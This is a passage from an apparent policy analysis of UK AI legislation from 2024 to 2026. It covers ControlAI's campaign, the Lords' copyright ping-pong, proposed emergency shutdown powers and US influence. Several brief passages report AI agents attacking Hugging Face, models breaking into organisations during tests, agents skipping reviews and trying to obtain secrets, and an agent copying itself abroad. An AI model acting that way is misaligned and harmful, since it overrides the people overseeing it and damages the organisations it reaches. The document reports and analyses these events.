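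Labour had already accepted the statement's only policy request, so a Labour MP could sign the statement and still claim to be supporting the manifesto. Viscount Camrose also signed, although as the Conservative minister he had told peers in May 2024 that it was too early to legislate. After leaving office, he called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

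One politician interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do, and complained of going home "very aware" with no idea what came next. García Martínez took this as a lesson in how to run a meeting, but it also shows a weakness of the campaign, because even a backbencher whom ControlAI had fully convinced could not make a minister introduce a bill.

### Who signed, and what they wanted

TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), citing the Guardian, reported on 9 December that ControlAI had more than 100 supporters. The figure is sound, since the group publishes the names, but it includes members of the devolved legislatures as well as Westminster. On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. If the proportions were similar in December, only about 75 of the first 100 could have voted on a bill at Westminster.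 *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the total at more than 125 by late July.

The May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that lgonza and a co-author wrote for a forum on charitable giving and global risks. Both belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, which they disclose. They compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. About three full-time staff had done most of the work, and nearly half of the uncommitted politicians they met went on to sign. However, the assessment's timeline starts in December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, so the campaign was a little slower than the assessment suggests.

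Speed is also a poor guide to whether a campaign will change the law. The 93 Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs. They came from several parties and made up 7% of the Commons. Defeating the government would have taken about 90 Labour rebels. The same assessment covers Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign that began in May 2005 and did produce a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and within 18 months the government had announced a Climate Change Bill. Signing such a motion is an easier commitment than ControlAI's, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem, but ministers in 2006 still faced a campaign backed by almost two-thirds of the Commons.

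At least 40 of the 63 signatories of PauseAI UK's letter also support ControlAI's campaign, so the two campaigns' supporters are closer to one fairly small group of interested politicians than to two separate groups.

ControlAI's supporters also disagreed about what should follow. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in public, told Ahmed that success for her would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI, as well as guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath wanted Britain to lead an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that even the military powers had an interest in one, because they could lose control of their own weapons systems. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by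 a Labour politician, called for the bill in the manifesto, but with a ban on pursuing superintelligence and with AISI as the regulator. Supporters of all these ideas could sign the same short statement, but a minister drafting a bill would have had to choose between them.

The first 100 supporters did not change the government's position. In December 2025 the technology department said that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology. Neither this response nor Feryal Clark's written answer in July addressed the developers of the most powerful models.

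The campaigners also spent their time with people who had little say over the decision. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies whose products they regulate, and lgonza and the co-author accept that the comparison is not like for like, since ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers. ControlAI did brief officials in the prime minister's office, and says it gave Downing Street a complete draft bill that the government could have started from.

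### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI first asked for regulation and later for prohibition. García Martínez writes that conversations turned to a ban as politicians came to understand the problem. The change also followed an international campaign in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a 30-word statement in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and some British parliamentarians, according to The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Peers raised the subject in two Lords debates in January 2026, one of them specifically on an international moratorium.

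On 11 September 2026, three days after Alex Sobel introduced the bill that ControlAI had written, the group published a letter to Andy Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers. They asked him to support the ban and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement with "a coalition of the willing". Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of Labour and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, also signed. The signatories were more senior than a typical group of rebels.

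The letter came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote a separate open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to step in. He thought governments had to act whether or not the industry's own warnings were sincere.

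The government refused to back the ban. ControlAI had made refusal easier by asking for much more than the manifesto had promised. Ministers who turned down the 2025 statement had to explain why they had not kept their word. In September 2026 they could reject the ban, which they had never promised, and say little about the regulation they had promised. The group had reasons to ask for more. A duty to share test results is not much protection if superintelligence really might kill everyone, and ministers had not delivered the smaller request either.

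Burnham's plans for the G20 came closer to what the signatories wanted. In late November he made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and AISI was due to propose technical standards for other governments to discuss. But he sought common principles on human control and openness, while the letter had asked for an agreement against superintelligence. It is unclear how much the campaign influenced him. He said he had also spoken to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported, and AISI had given him its own warning.

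### What the public wanted

Campaigners could claim that most of the public agreed with them about regulation. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a nationally representative survey of more than 3,500 UK residents. About 88% of respondents thought it was important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

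Few policies are that popular, and the power in question goes further than Labour's short bill would have, based on press descriptions of it. However, the question was about stopping any AI product that had turned out to be dangerous, whether a faulty medical chatbot or a frontier model. Someone could answer yes and still oppose Sobel's plan to ban a kind of AI before it existed.

The 88% figure also does not measure how strongly people felt. Agreeing that dangerous products should be stoppable required no trade-off, since the question did not make respondents choose between, for example, an AI law and shorter hospital waiting lists. A government can safely ignore even a nearly universal opinion if few people vote on it.

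ControlAI's mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers by spring 2026, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author credit these with winning the support of between five and ten politicians. Ten thousand emails is a respectable number for a small group working on an unfamiliar subject, but spread evenly over 650 constituencies, it is about 15 for each MP over a period of months.

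## Amendments to government bills: AI and copyright, then emergency shutdown powers

An amendment to a government bill can change the law if both Houses accept it. In 2025 Baroness Kidron, the crossbencher who later signed PauseAI UK's letter, tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies reveal whose work they had copied. Peers backed her in five votes, and each time the Commons overturned the result. A year later, supporters of controls on frontier AI tried to amend a cyber security bill.

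### The four options on copyright

A company that copies protected works in Britain to train a model generally needs a licence from their owners, though some exceptions apply. If the copying happens in another country, that country's law governs it. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister responsible for the data bill in the Lords, gave this summary on 4 June 2025 and added that the law was "complex and disputed", according to Hansard.

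In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing it. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) sets out the four options:

- leave copyright law unchanged
- strengthen it, so that developers need a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining
- create a data mining exception but let rights holders reserve their works, with supporting measures on transparency

Ministers preferred the last of these, the text and data mining opt-out. A photographer keeps her rights under existing law without having to do anything, but the opt-out would have let a developer copy her pictures unless she had objected. She would have needed to know about the rule and object in a form that every web crawler (a program that collects material from websites) could recognise. Even then, copies of her pictures on other people's websites might not have carried her objection.

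The government promised not to introduce the exception until rights holders had an effective way to opt out. One peer told the Lords on 11 June 2025 that no such system existed or was close to existing, as Hansard records.

Some leading developers wanted more freedom than ministers were offering with the opt-out. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, told peers that OpenAI had called for a broad exemption in its response to the consultation. Google thought that training on the open web should be free, and warned that excessive transparency requirements could hold back AI in Britain. The opt-out was supposed to be a compromise, but it also gave writers and musicians less protection than they already had.

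### Why peers used the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill reformed the data protection regulator, set up a system for proving one's identity online and created "smart data" schemes like open banking, in which customers can share their account data with other companies. It did not contain the opt-out, although press reports often say it did. Viscount Camrose, whose party had proposed many of the bill's measures in government, pointed out that the original plans did not deal with AI and copyright.

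Even some peers blurred the distinction between weakening copyright law and failing to help artists use it. Lord Baker of Dorking, a Conservative, said that many artists would suffer financially because of the bill. Jones correctly replied that the bill did not weaken copyright law. Kidron's complaint was that the law already protected artists in principle, but the bill did nothing to help them use that protection.

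The bill suited Kidron because it was about access to data, and AI companies train their models on data. Ministers also needed it to pass, whereas they could let a private member's bill run out of time. They had introduced it in the Lords in October 2024, so peers were already examining it when the copyright consultation opened. No copyright bill was forthcoming, and Kidron thought the government's own process would take three years or more to produce a law. She wanted protection in the meantime.

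### From transparency duties to a draft bill

The January vote took place before ping-pong began, so some accounts count five government defeats and others four. Dates are a safer guide.

| Date in 2025 | House | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Make AI companies comply with copyright law and disclose their crawlers and training data | Passed, 145 to 126 |
| Spring | Commons | Remove the January clauses | Clauses removed |
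| 12 May | Lords | Make ministers write regulations on transparency | Passed, 272 to 125 |
| 14 May | Commons | The 12 May amendment | Rejected on grounds of financial privilege |
| 19 May | Lords | A reworded transparency duty | Passed, 287 to 118 |
| 22 May | Commons | The 19 May amendment | Rejected on grounds of financial privilege |
| 2 June | Lords | Require a statement to MPs and a draft bill | Passed, 242 to 116 |
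| 3 June | Commons | The 2 June amendment | Rejected as unnecessary and premature |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on the 2 June amendment | Passed, 221 to 116 |
| 10 June | Commons | Replace it with the government's own amendments | Passed |
| 11 June | Lords | Accept the Commons text | Bill agreed |

Kidron's January clauses required AI companies to comply with British copyright law and to be open about their crawlers and the material they used in training. Companies already have to obey the law, but a novelist has little chance of proving that a company copied her work if it keeps its training data secret. The transparency requirement would have given her the evidence she needed to sue.

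MPs removed the clauses. Ministers instead offered to publish an economic impact assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

Kidron thought this was too slow. In May she concentrated on transparency and proposed requiring ministers to write regulations that would make developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. She won the vote on 12 May by 147, up from a margin of 19 in January.

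The Commons answered by invoking financial privilege, because a transparency regime would cost public money to run and enforce. Kidron reworded the amendment and won again, this time by 169 votes. The Commons rejected it on the same ground.

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a Conservative, accused ministers of wasting these two rounds by "hiding behind points of process". That was only partly fair. Ministers do not decide which amendments affect public money, but they could have asked MPs to accept the amendments anyway or proposed a cheaper version of their own. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer and former MP, complained that ministers had given MPs no alternative, only a choice between yes and no.

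On 2 June Kidron asked for much less. Her amendment would have required ministers to make a statement to the Commons and, within three months of publishing their report and assessment, to publish a draft bill on copyright infringement and transparency. A committee would then have examined the draft before the government introduced the bill itself. Developers would not have had to disclose anything until Parliament passed a further Act.

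This version gave the Commons no financial grounds for rejecting it, so MPs had to object to its substance. They said that the statement was unnecessary because the government was already going to report, and that the deadline for a draft bill was inappropriate. Kidron told peers that MPs had dealt with the amendment in under 40 minutes. Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs voted for it, but Labour's majority was more than enough to reject it.

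### Would transparency have prejudged the consultation?

The government argued that it could not decide what the law should be before studying the 11,500 responses to its consultation. It also wanted to deal with transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement together. Jones said that a draft bill was "not a plan to solve the problem" and that a duty to produce one might delay the reforms peers wanted.

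This was a good reason not to choose between the four options yet, but a weaker reason to refuse a transparency duty. The government's preferred option already included transparency measures. Licensing in all cases would have needed them too, since owners cannot charge for copying they do not know about. If the law had stayed the same, transparency would have helped people enforce it. Only a broad exception would have made most of Kidron's duty redundant.

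Ministers had a stronger case on the details. A list of every web page in a training set would be huge and of little use to a human reader, while a short summary might not tell a novelist whether her book was included. Developers also consider their choice of data a trade secret. But the May amendments left such details to regulations, which ministers would have written themselves.

Chris Bryant, the minister who dealt with the amendments in the Commons, asked what use transparency was if a company refused to comply and nobody could enforce it. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher and artist, replied that some companies would comply, and that a clear rule would help them because they were losing out to competitors that took what they wanted without paying. This is a reasonable answer for companies that already want to buy licences, but it does not show how Britain would enforce transparency on an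 unwilling company that trained its model in California.

Peers repeatedly warned that with every month of delay, developers copied more work and rights holders found it harder to bring a case. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher, compared the government's position to locking the front door and leaving the back door open. Some peers also suspected that ministers were trying to please the United States, although Jones said the American trade deal contained no side agreement on the subject.

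### The artists' campaign

The creative industries gave Kidron's amendments a public following that campaigners for AI safety never had. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians backed *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios whose track titles together spelled out a protest against the government's plans. In May more than 400 writers, musicians and other artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to Keir Starmer supporting the transparency amendment.

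Peers spent more time discussing people who earn very little than famous supporters. Berkeley said he knew composers, painters and writers who received copyright payments of £2, £3 or £50. Kidron said the creative sector employed 2.4 million people and was worth £126 billion. Lord Baker warned that Labour had turned pensioners and farmers against it within a year, and that creative workers were a much larger group than farmers.

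Many speakers had a personal stake. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had introduced the bill on public authorities' algorithms, chaired a society that collects payments for authors. Berkeley wrote music and Freyberg belonged to an artists' rights organisation. They declared these interests, and their experience made the debate better informed. It also meant peers heard far more from people who sell creative work than from British companies that wanted to build models with it.

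The campaign's supporters had different concerns. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat and former children's television presenter, said a stranger had recognised her voice in a supermarket. She feared that a company could imitate it in an advert without asking her. A transparency duty would have let her find out whether a developer had used her recordings, but copyright does not protect a voice as such. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, therefore proposed new rights over a person's voice, image, name and likeness.

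Brennan also doubted that licensing would do much for ordinary musicians. The major record companies were already negotiating with AI music services such as Suno. He expected them to accept modest fees and a share in the businesses, while songwriters and session players had no part in the talks. Kidron's amendments would have strengthened copyright owners, who are often publishers and record companies rather than the people who made the work.

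### The threat to the whole bill on 4 June

Until June, peers had answered each rejection with a new amendment. On 4 June Kidron asked them to insist on the old one, which risked double insistence and the loss of the bill.

Jones warned peers that they were risking the entire bill. The bill would let coroners obtain data from social media companies after a child's death and create offences covering intimate deepfakes. The government also expected it to add £10 billion to the economy and save the health service 140,000 hours of staff time a year. Jones argued that the elected House had made its view clear and that peers should respect it.

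Kidron replied that her motion could not by itself cause the bill to fail. She had checked this with the office that advises peers on legislation. The Commons could accept her amendment, replace it with another or insist on rejecting it. Because peers would be insisting for the first time, only that last choice, a double insistence, would lose the bill. She also promised not to press the matter again, whatever the Commons did.

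She was right about the procedure. Jones could fairly say that peers were raising the stakes, because ministers who had refused to compromise would now have to offer something or lose a bill they needed. The government could not use the Parliament Acts to override the Lords, since the bill had begun there. But peers use ping-pong to try to make ministers offer something, and Kidron had given up her strongest leverage before the vote by promising to accept the result.

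Some of her Labour supporters were unwilling to keep opposing the government. Lord Knight of Weymouth had not voted with the government on the issue before, and thought ministers had handled it "appallingly". He now supported it because the bill was in danger, the elected House had repeatedly given its view and ministers had made a modest concession. He also called the bill a manifesto commitment. Under the Salisbury convention, peers do not block bills that carry out the governing party's manifesto. Clement-Jones disputed that the bill was a manifesto commitment and said the convention did not apply.

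Brennan, who had backed Kidron until then, also declined to vote with her. He had been an MP for 23 years and could not bring himself to defy the Commons over an amendment that he and its supporters both considered inadequate. Kidron still won by 221 votes to 116, a majority of 105, down from 126 two days earlier.

### Why peers stopped on 11 June

Ministers chose the second of Kidron's three options but did the minimum it required. On 10 June the Commons replaced her amendment with the same changes that peers had turned down on 4 June. These changes formally counted as an alternative, which avoided double insistence. Kidron called this a pretence and complained that the government had brought back amendments "as if they had not been resoundingly rejected already".

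She kept her promise and did not table another amendment. Berkeley took over with a proposal to change copyright law itself. It would have required AI companies to state publicly which copyright works they used and how they got them, unless they had agreed a licence with the owner. He reasoned that companies now compete largely on the quality of their data, so they would rather pay for a licence than show rivals what they had used. Copyright owners enforce their rights through private lawsuits, so the duty would need no regulator and the Commons would have no reason to invoke financial privilege.

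The scheme answered the objection about public money better than the May versions had. Freyberg pointed out that the idea was not new, since businesses that use music or other works already have to report what they use to collecting societies. But the scheme depended on companies admitting to unlicensed copying, and any that did not would have been hard to catch.

By then the opposition was no longer prepared to fight. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative who supported Berkeley, said that his party's whips had told its peers not to challenge the Commons repeatedly. Camrose had said on 4 June that a responsible opposition would ultimately respect the elected chamber. Ministers had scheduled the debate for the dinner break, and the government's chief whip told members to be brief, complaining that the House had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on ping-pong.

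Peers agreed the bill that day without Berkeley's amendment. They could still have blocked it but did not want to. Kidron and her allies had campaigned for its provisions on bereaved parents and coroners, so if the bill had collapsed, she would have lost this campaign and the results of an earlier one.

### What the Act required, and what became of the opt-out

The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. It gave ministers nine months to publish the economic impact assessment and the report, and required a progress statement within six months if they had not finished. The report had to make proposals on:

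- technical ways to control how AI developers obtain and use copyright works
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data
- what developers should disclose about the works they use
- licensing
- enforcement, including by a regulator

Pressure from peers had led ministers to cut the deadline from 12 months to nine and to add the progress statement, the proposals on enforcement and a requirement to consider AI systems developed abroad. But the duties bound only the government, not AI companies, and Hogan Lovells called them "much watered down reporting obligations".

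Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also announced a cross-party working group of parliamentarians on 6 June. The select committee chairs he invited were unimpressed, because their committees had already taken a lot of evidence on the subject. That month he decided to include copyright in the comprehensive AI bill, but the bill never appeared.

The report and assessment were due in March 2026. That month the government abandoned its preference for the opt-out. It had no plans to amend copyright law, so in practice Britain was left with the first of the four options from 2024, which was to leave the law unchanged.

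Ministers formally changed the policy nine months after peers let the bill through, so the victory was less immediate than the Society for Computers & Law suggests when it describes the ping-pong as ending with the government giving up its preferred option. Still, the votes had shown that any future bill containing an opt-out would face a very hostile House of Lords, which must have made an opt-out less attractive.

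Kidron's supporters had also wanted developers to disclose what they used, but they won no binding requirement. The same round-up, from November 2026, reports that creators and publishers still worried about AI companies using their work without consent. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI had just called for stronger copyright and for disclosure by developers, much as peers had in January 2025.

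### An emergency power to shut down AI

In the final debate on the data bill, one defeated peer took comfort that if AI was going to change everything, it would come up in every bill. The next opportunity came when the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. The bill covered data centres, where frontier models run, so amendments about dangerous AI could fall within its scope.

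Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed a new clause for the Commons report stage. According to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would have let regulations give the technology secretary "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the threshold for using these powers was a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. According to TechRound, 11 MPs and ControlAI supported the clause.

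If an AI agent in a British data centre had begun attacking the electricity grid and its operator could not stop it, Sobel's clause would have allowed a minister to order the data centre to switch off the agent or, if that failed, to close down altogether. But ministers would have had to make regulations beforehand, and under the clause they "may" do so but did not have to. A government that disliked the power could therefore have left it unused, as it could have done with much of Lord Holmes's AI bill.

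The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026 without the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted 255 to 77 that day against requiring a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology.

The bill had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July, and peers began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and peers arrived with several proposals on AI:

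- Clement-Jones revived the last-resort power, with the option of shutting down data centres as well as AI systems
- Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute (AISI)
- Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the current patchwork of regulators

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes the second and third of these, and reports that the government was resisting a single regulator. Tarassenko's amendments came closest to the law Labour had promised. Clement-Jones's amendment got most of the publicity. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called the shutdown power a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure.

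### The government's objection

The Cabinet Office rejected the "kill switch" in September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) adds that the government was considering whether it needed other targeted, proportionate measures.

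Clement-Jones's amendment proposed a power over AI systems running in Britain, which would be useful even if it could not stop AI everywhere. Most of the leading models come from American companies, and a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Virginia. Closing a dangerous agent's British host would also achieve little if the agent had already copied itself abroad.

Stronger objections concern the harm that using the power could cause. A large data centre serves many customers, so an order to close it could cut off a hospital or a bank that had nothing to do with the dangerous system. Ministers would also have to decide quickly, on technical evidence that might be wrong. A narrower power to shut down a single AI system would reduce the damage, but only if the operator could isolate it from the data centre's other systems.

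The critics quoted by ITPro welcomed efforts to protect national security but thought British companies also needed to depend less on foreign technology. MPs had voted down the strategy meant to address that dependence in June.

Peers had less leverage than in 2025. The cyber bill, unlike the data bill, had started in the Commons, so ministers could in principle have used the Parliament Acts to override the Lords. Shutdown powers also had no campaign behind them like that of the creative industries.

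### The government's own AI clause

On 12 October ministers announced that they would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from new AI risks, and look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). They tabled their own amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

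In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment was far more ambitious and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. She objected that ministers had introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

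Smith was writing as a critic of regulation, and the official account sounds much more modest. The two may be compatible, because a clause that leaves the details to later regulations can permit a lot even if its aim is modest. On her reading, Britain would have gained some of the testing powers that Labour promised in 2024, but only over developers that supplied an essential service. Even someone who wanted those powers could reasonably share her complaint about scrutiny.

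She also warned that regulation was already delaying British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures suggest that companies take local rules into account, but they cannot show the effect of a British frontier AI law because Britain did not have one.

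The Lords added the AI clause to the bill, and MPs debated it in November. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. He considers this inadequate because many businesses do not know what their agents are doing and so have no oversight to lose. His company sells such oversight, but it had also found its own agents skipping reviews and, in one case, trying to obtain secrets from a live system.

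As Miller describes it, the clause would help officials investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face afterwards, whereas Clement-Jones wanted ministers to be able to stop one in progress. The bill had still not become law at the end of November, and even the minister in charge was unsure what the clause would cover in practice. When Chi Onwurah asked him in the Commons for an example of an incident it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

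## How far deference to the United States explains the delay

Supporters of AI legislation often blamed the United States for the bill's delay. Lord Holmes complained in early 2025 that the government had changed its approach and was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Chi Onwurah had raised a similar suspicion in a question to Patrick Vallance.

The deference argument is that ministers put the bill off until they knew what Donald Trump's administration would tolerate. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British duty to hand over models for testing would have fallen mainly on American companies, and the administration disliked foreign rules for them. Britain wanted those companies' investment and a trade deal that would protect it from American tariffs, and ministers could expect the bill to put both at risk. Waiting seemed to do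 little harm by comparison, because developers were already letting AISI test many of their models.

The argument that deference to the United States explains the delay is plausible at every step. However, a government that simply expected regulation to slow economic growth would have behaved in much the same way, so the delay alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The unnamed Labour sources

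The claim about the government's motive comes mainly from a Guardian report of February 2025, which relied on unnamed Labour sources. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* repeats the story and cites three Labour sources for the bill's delay until the summer. It adds that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American technology firms, but gives no source for this. The article therefore offers better evidence for the new timetable than for the reason behind it.

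Lewis Silkin also presented the delay as a decision to align with the United States, citing the Guardian. Several articles that seem to confirm one another therefore rest on the same few people. A "Labour source" could be an adviser who attended the meetings or an MP who heard about them secondhand. A source might also blame Trump out of frustration at not getting the bill, or to excuse their own failure to get it drafted.

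A second Guardian report, in June, covered the delay to Peter Kyle's comprehensive bill. The copyright dispute in the Lords was an obvious domestic cause.

City AM also reported that Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. So part of the government was courting companies that another part had promised to regulate. The two aims probably conflicted, but this does not show that Mandelson asked anyone to hold back the bill.

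### The Paris summit

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept" this, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but Kyle, who was representing Britain in Paris, almost certainly understood that the warning applied to any government planning new duties for these companies.

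The same day, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that 57 countries, including China and India, supported it, as did the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission.

Downing Street said the communique lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), adding that the decision was about Britain's own interest in balancing opportunity and security. The next morning Alex Norris, the communities minister, also denied to Sky News that Britain was following the US.

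Law Gazette noted that the two governments seemed to have refused to sign the declaration for opposite reasons. Britain found it too vague, while Vance worried about too much regulation. If ministers meant what they said, they wanted a text that was tougher on security, and the bill they were postponing had the same purpose.

Ministers never identified the passages they objected to in the international AI declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words Britain had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to the Earl of Effingham on the subject and repeated the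 February statement almost word for word. If ministers had a specific objection, they could probably have stated it after five months.

Even if Britain refused to sign the declaration in order to please Washington, that would not prove ministers delayed the bill for the same reason. The declaration placed no enforceable duties on developers, so Britain gave up little by not signing. The bill was a manifesto commitment with a specific purpose, so dropping it would have been a much larger concession to Washington.

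In a part of her letter more relevant to the bill, Twycross wrote that AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security" and keep the burden on business low. Three days earlier, according to Parallel Parliament, Vallance had told peers that AI was "not a domestic but a global issue", which Britain had to deal with alongside the United States and the EU. These are among the clearest admissions by ministers that other governments' views affected their plans. But governments also have ordinary reasons to coordinate, since companies would rather face one set of tests than three, and Vallance mentioned the EU as well as the United States.

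### Starmer at the White House

Keir Starmer visited Trump on 27 February, when Britain faced the threat of US tariffs. Trump had already decided to tax steel and aluminium imports, including Britain's. Starmer told reporters he was working "very hard" to keep Britain from becoming a target, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. The official summary, *PM meeting with President Trump* (2025), records that the leaders agreed to work towards "a trade deal focused on tech".

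At the White House press conference, Starmer said that Britain and America took a similar approach to AI and were seizing the opportunities instead of "over-regulating these new technologies". In his next sentence he announced work on an economic deal with advanced technology at its core. The government published the text on its website as *Prime Minister's remarks at the White House Press Conference*.

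This is the strongest evidence on the public record, because it comes from the prime minister and mentions restraint in regulating alongside the deal he wanted. Still, he was a guest asking for a favour, and he spent much of the speech looking for common ground between the two countries, including golf. A supporter of a short law on testing could also have said they opposed over-regulation. He did not mention the bill, and his ministers kept promising to consult on it.

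### Did the delay follow events in Washington?

Trump won the election on 5 November 2024. The bill was not yet late, since even the unofficial target was Christmas. But his victory cannot explain why Labour had come into office without a draft and had published no proposals in its first four months.

Trump's victory did not end the plan at once. Kyle renewed his promise that same month, and on 10 January 2025, ten days before the inauguration, ministers told MPs that a law was necessary, so they still seemed willing to go ahead.

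The tone changed in February, when Vallance told MPs there was no bill "at the moment". By then Trump was in office, Vance had spoken in Paris and trade talks were about to begin, so the timing fits the deference argument fairly well. It also fits a less dramatic explanation, that the Christmas target had passed and ministers had to admit they had nothing to show.

If tariffs had been the main worry, ministers should have felt freer to legislate after Britain and the United States struck a trade deal in May 2025. On 18 September Trump and Starmer signed a technology agreement, which Starmer said confirmed the two countries as "first partners in science and technology" (*PM's remarks at State Visit press conference*, 2025). Two months later, a minister told peers that she could not confirm when a bill would appear. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that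 Lord Clement-Jones then asked whether the lack of a bill in 2026 would demonstrate the influence of big technology companies. The minister replied that it was too early to decide on legislation while talks about copyright continued, and did not address the question of influence.

The delay outlasted both the tariff and the technology negotiations. That counts against deference as an explanation, but not decisively, because a president who has agreed to lower a tariff can threaten to raise it again. Britain also had more to lose after September, because it had a technology agreement to protect.

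A better test came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on frontier AI and security. Two days later, peers debating Holmes's case for an AI law disagreed about what the order did. One believed it compelled companies to submit new models for review, while another urged ministers to go further than the Americans by making review mandatory. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes the order's policy as working "collaboratively with the private sector". On either reading, Washington had moved towards government review of powerful models before release, so a British testing duty should have become easier to defend to the Americans.

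British policy did not change. Towards the end of the debate, a peer asked the minister directly why the government had abandoned its original approach. According to Westminster Brief, the minister repeated the familiar case for leaving AI to existing regulators. She did not mention the United States, though few ministers would tell Parliament that they had changed a domestic policy to suit a foreign government. If American hostility had been the main obstacle, the softer American position should have helped the bill. Perhaps, however, Trump was happy to vet American models himself but would have resented a British regulator doing it.

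### Pressure, anticipation and growth

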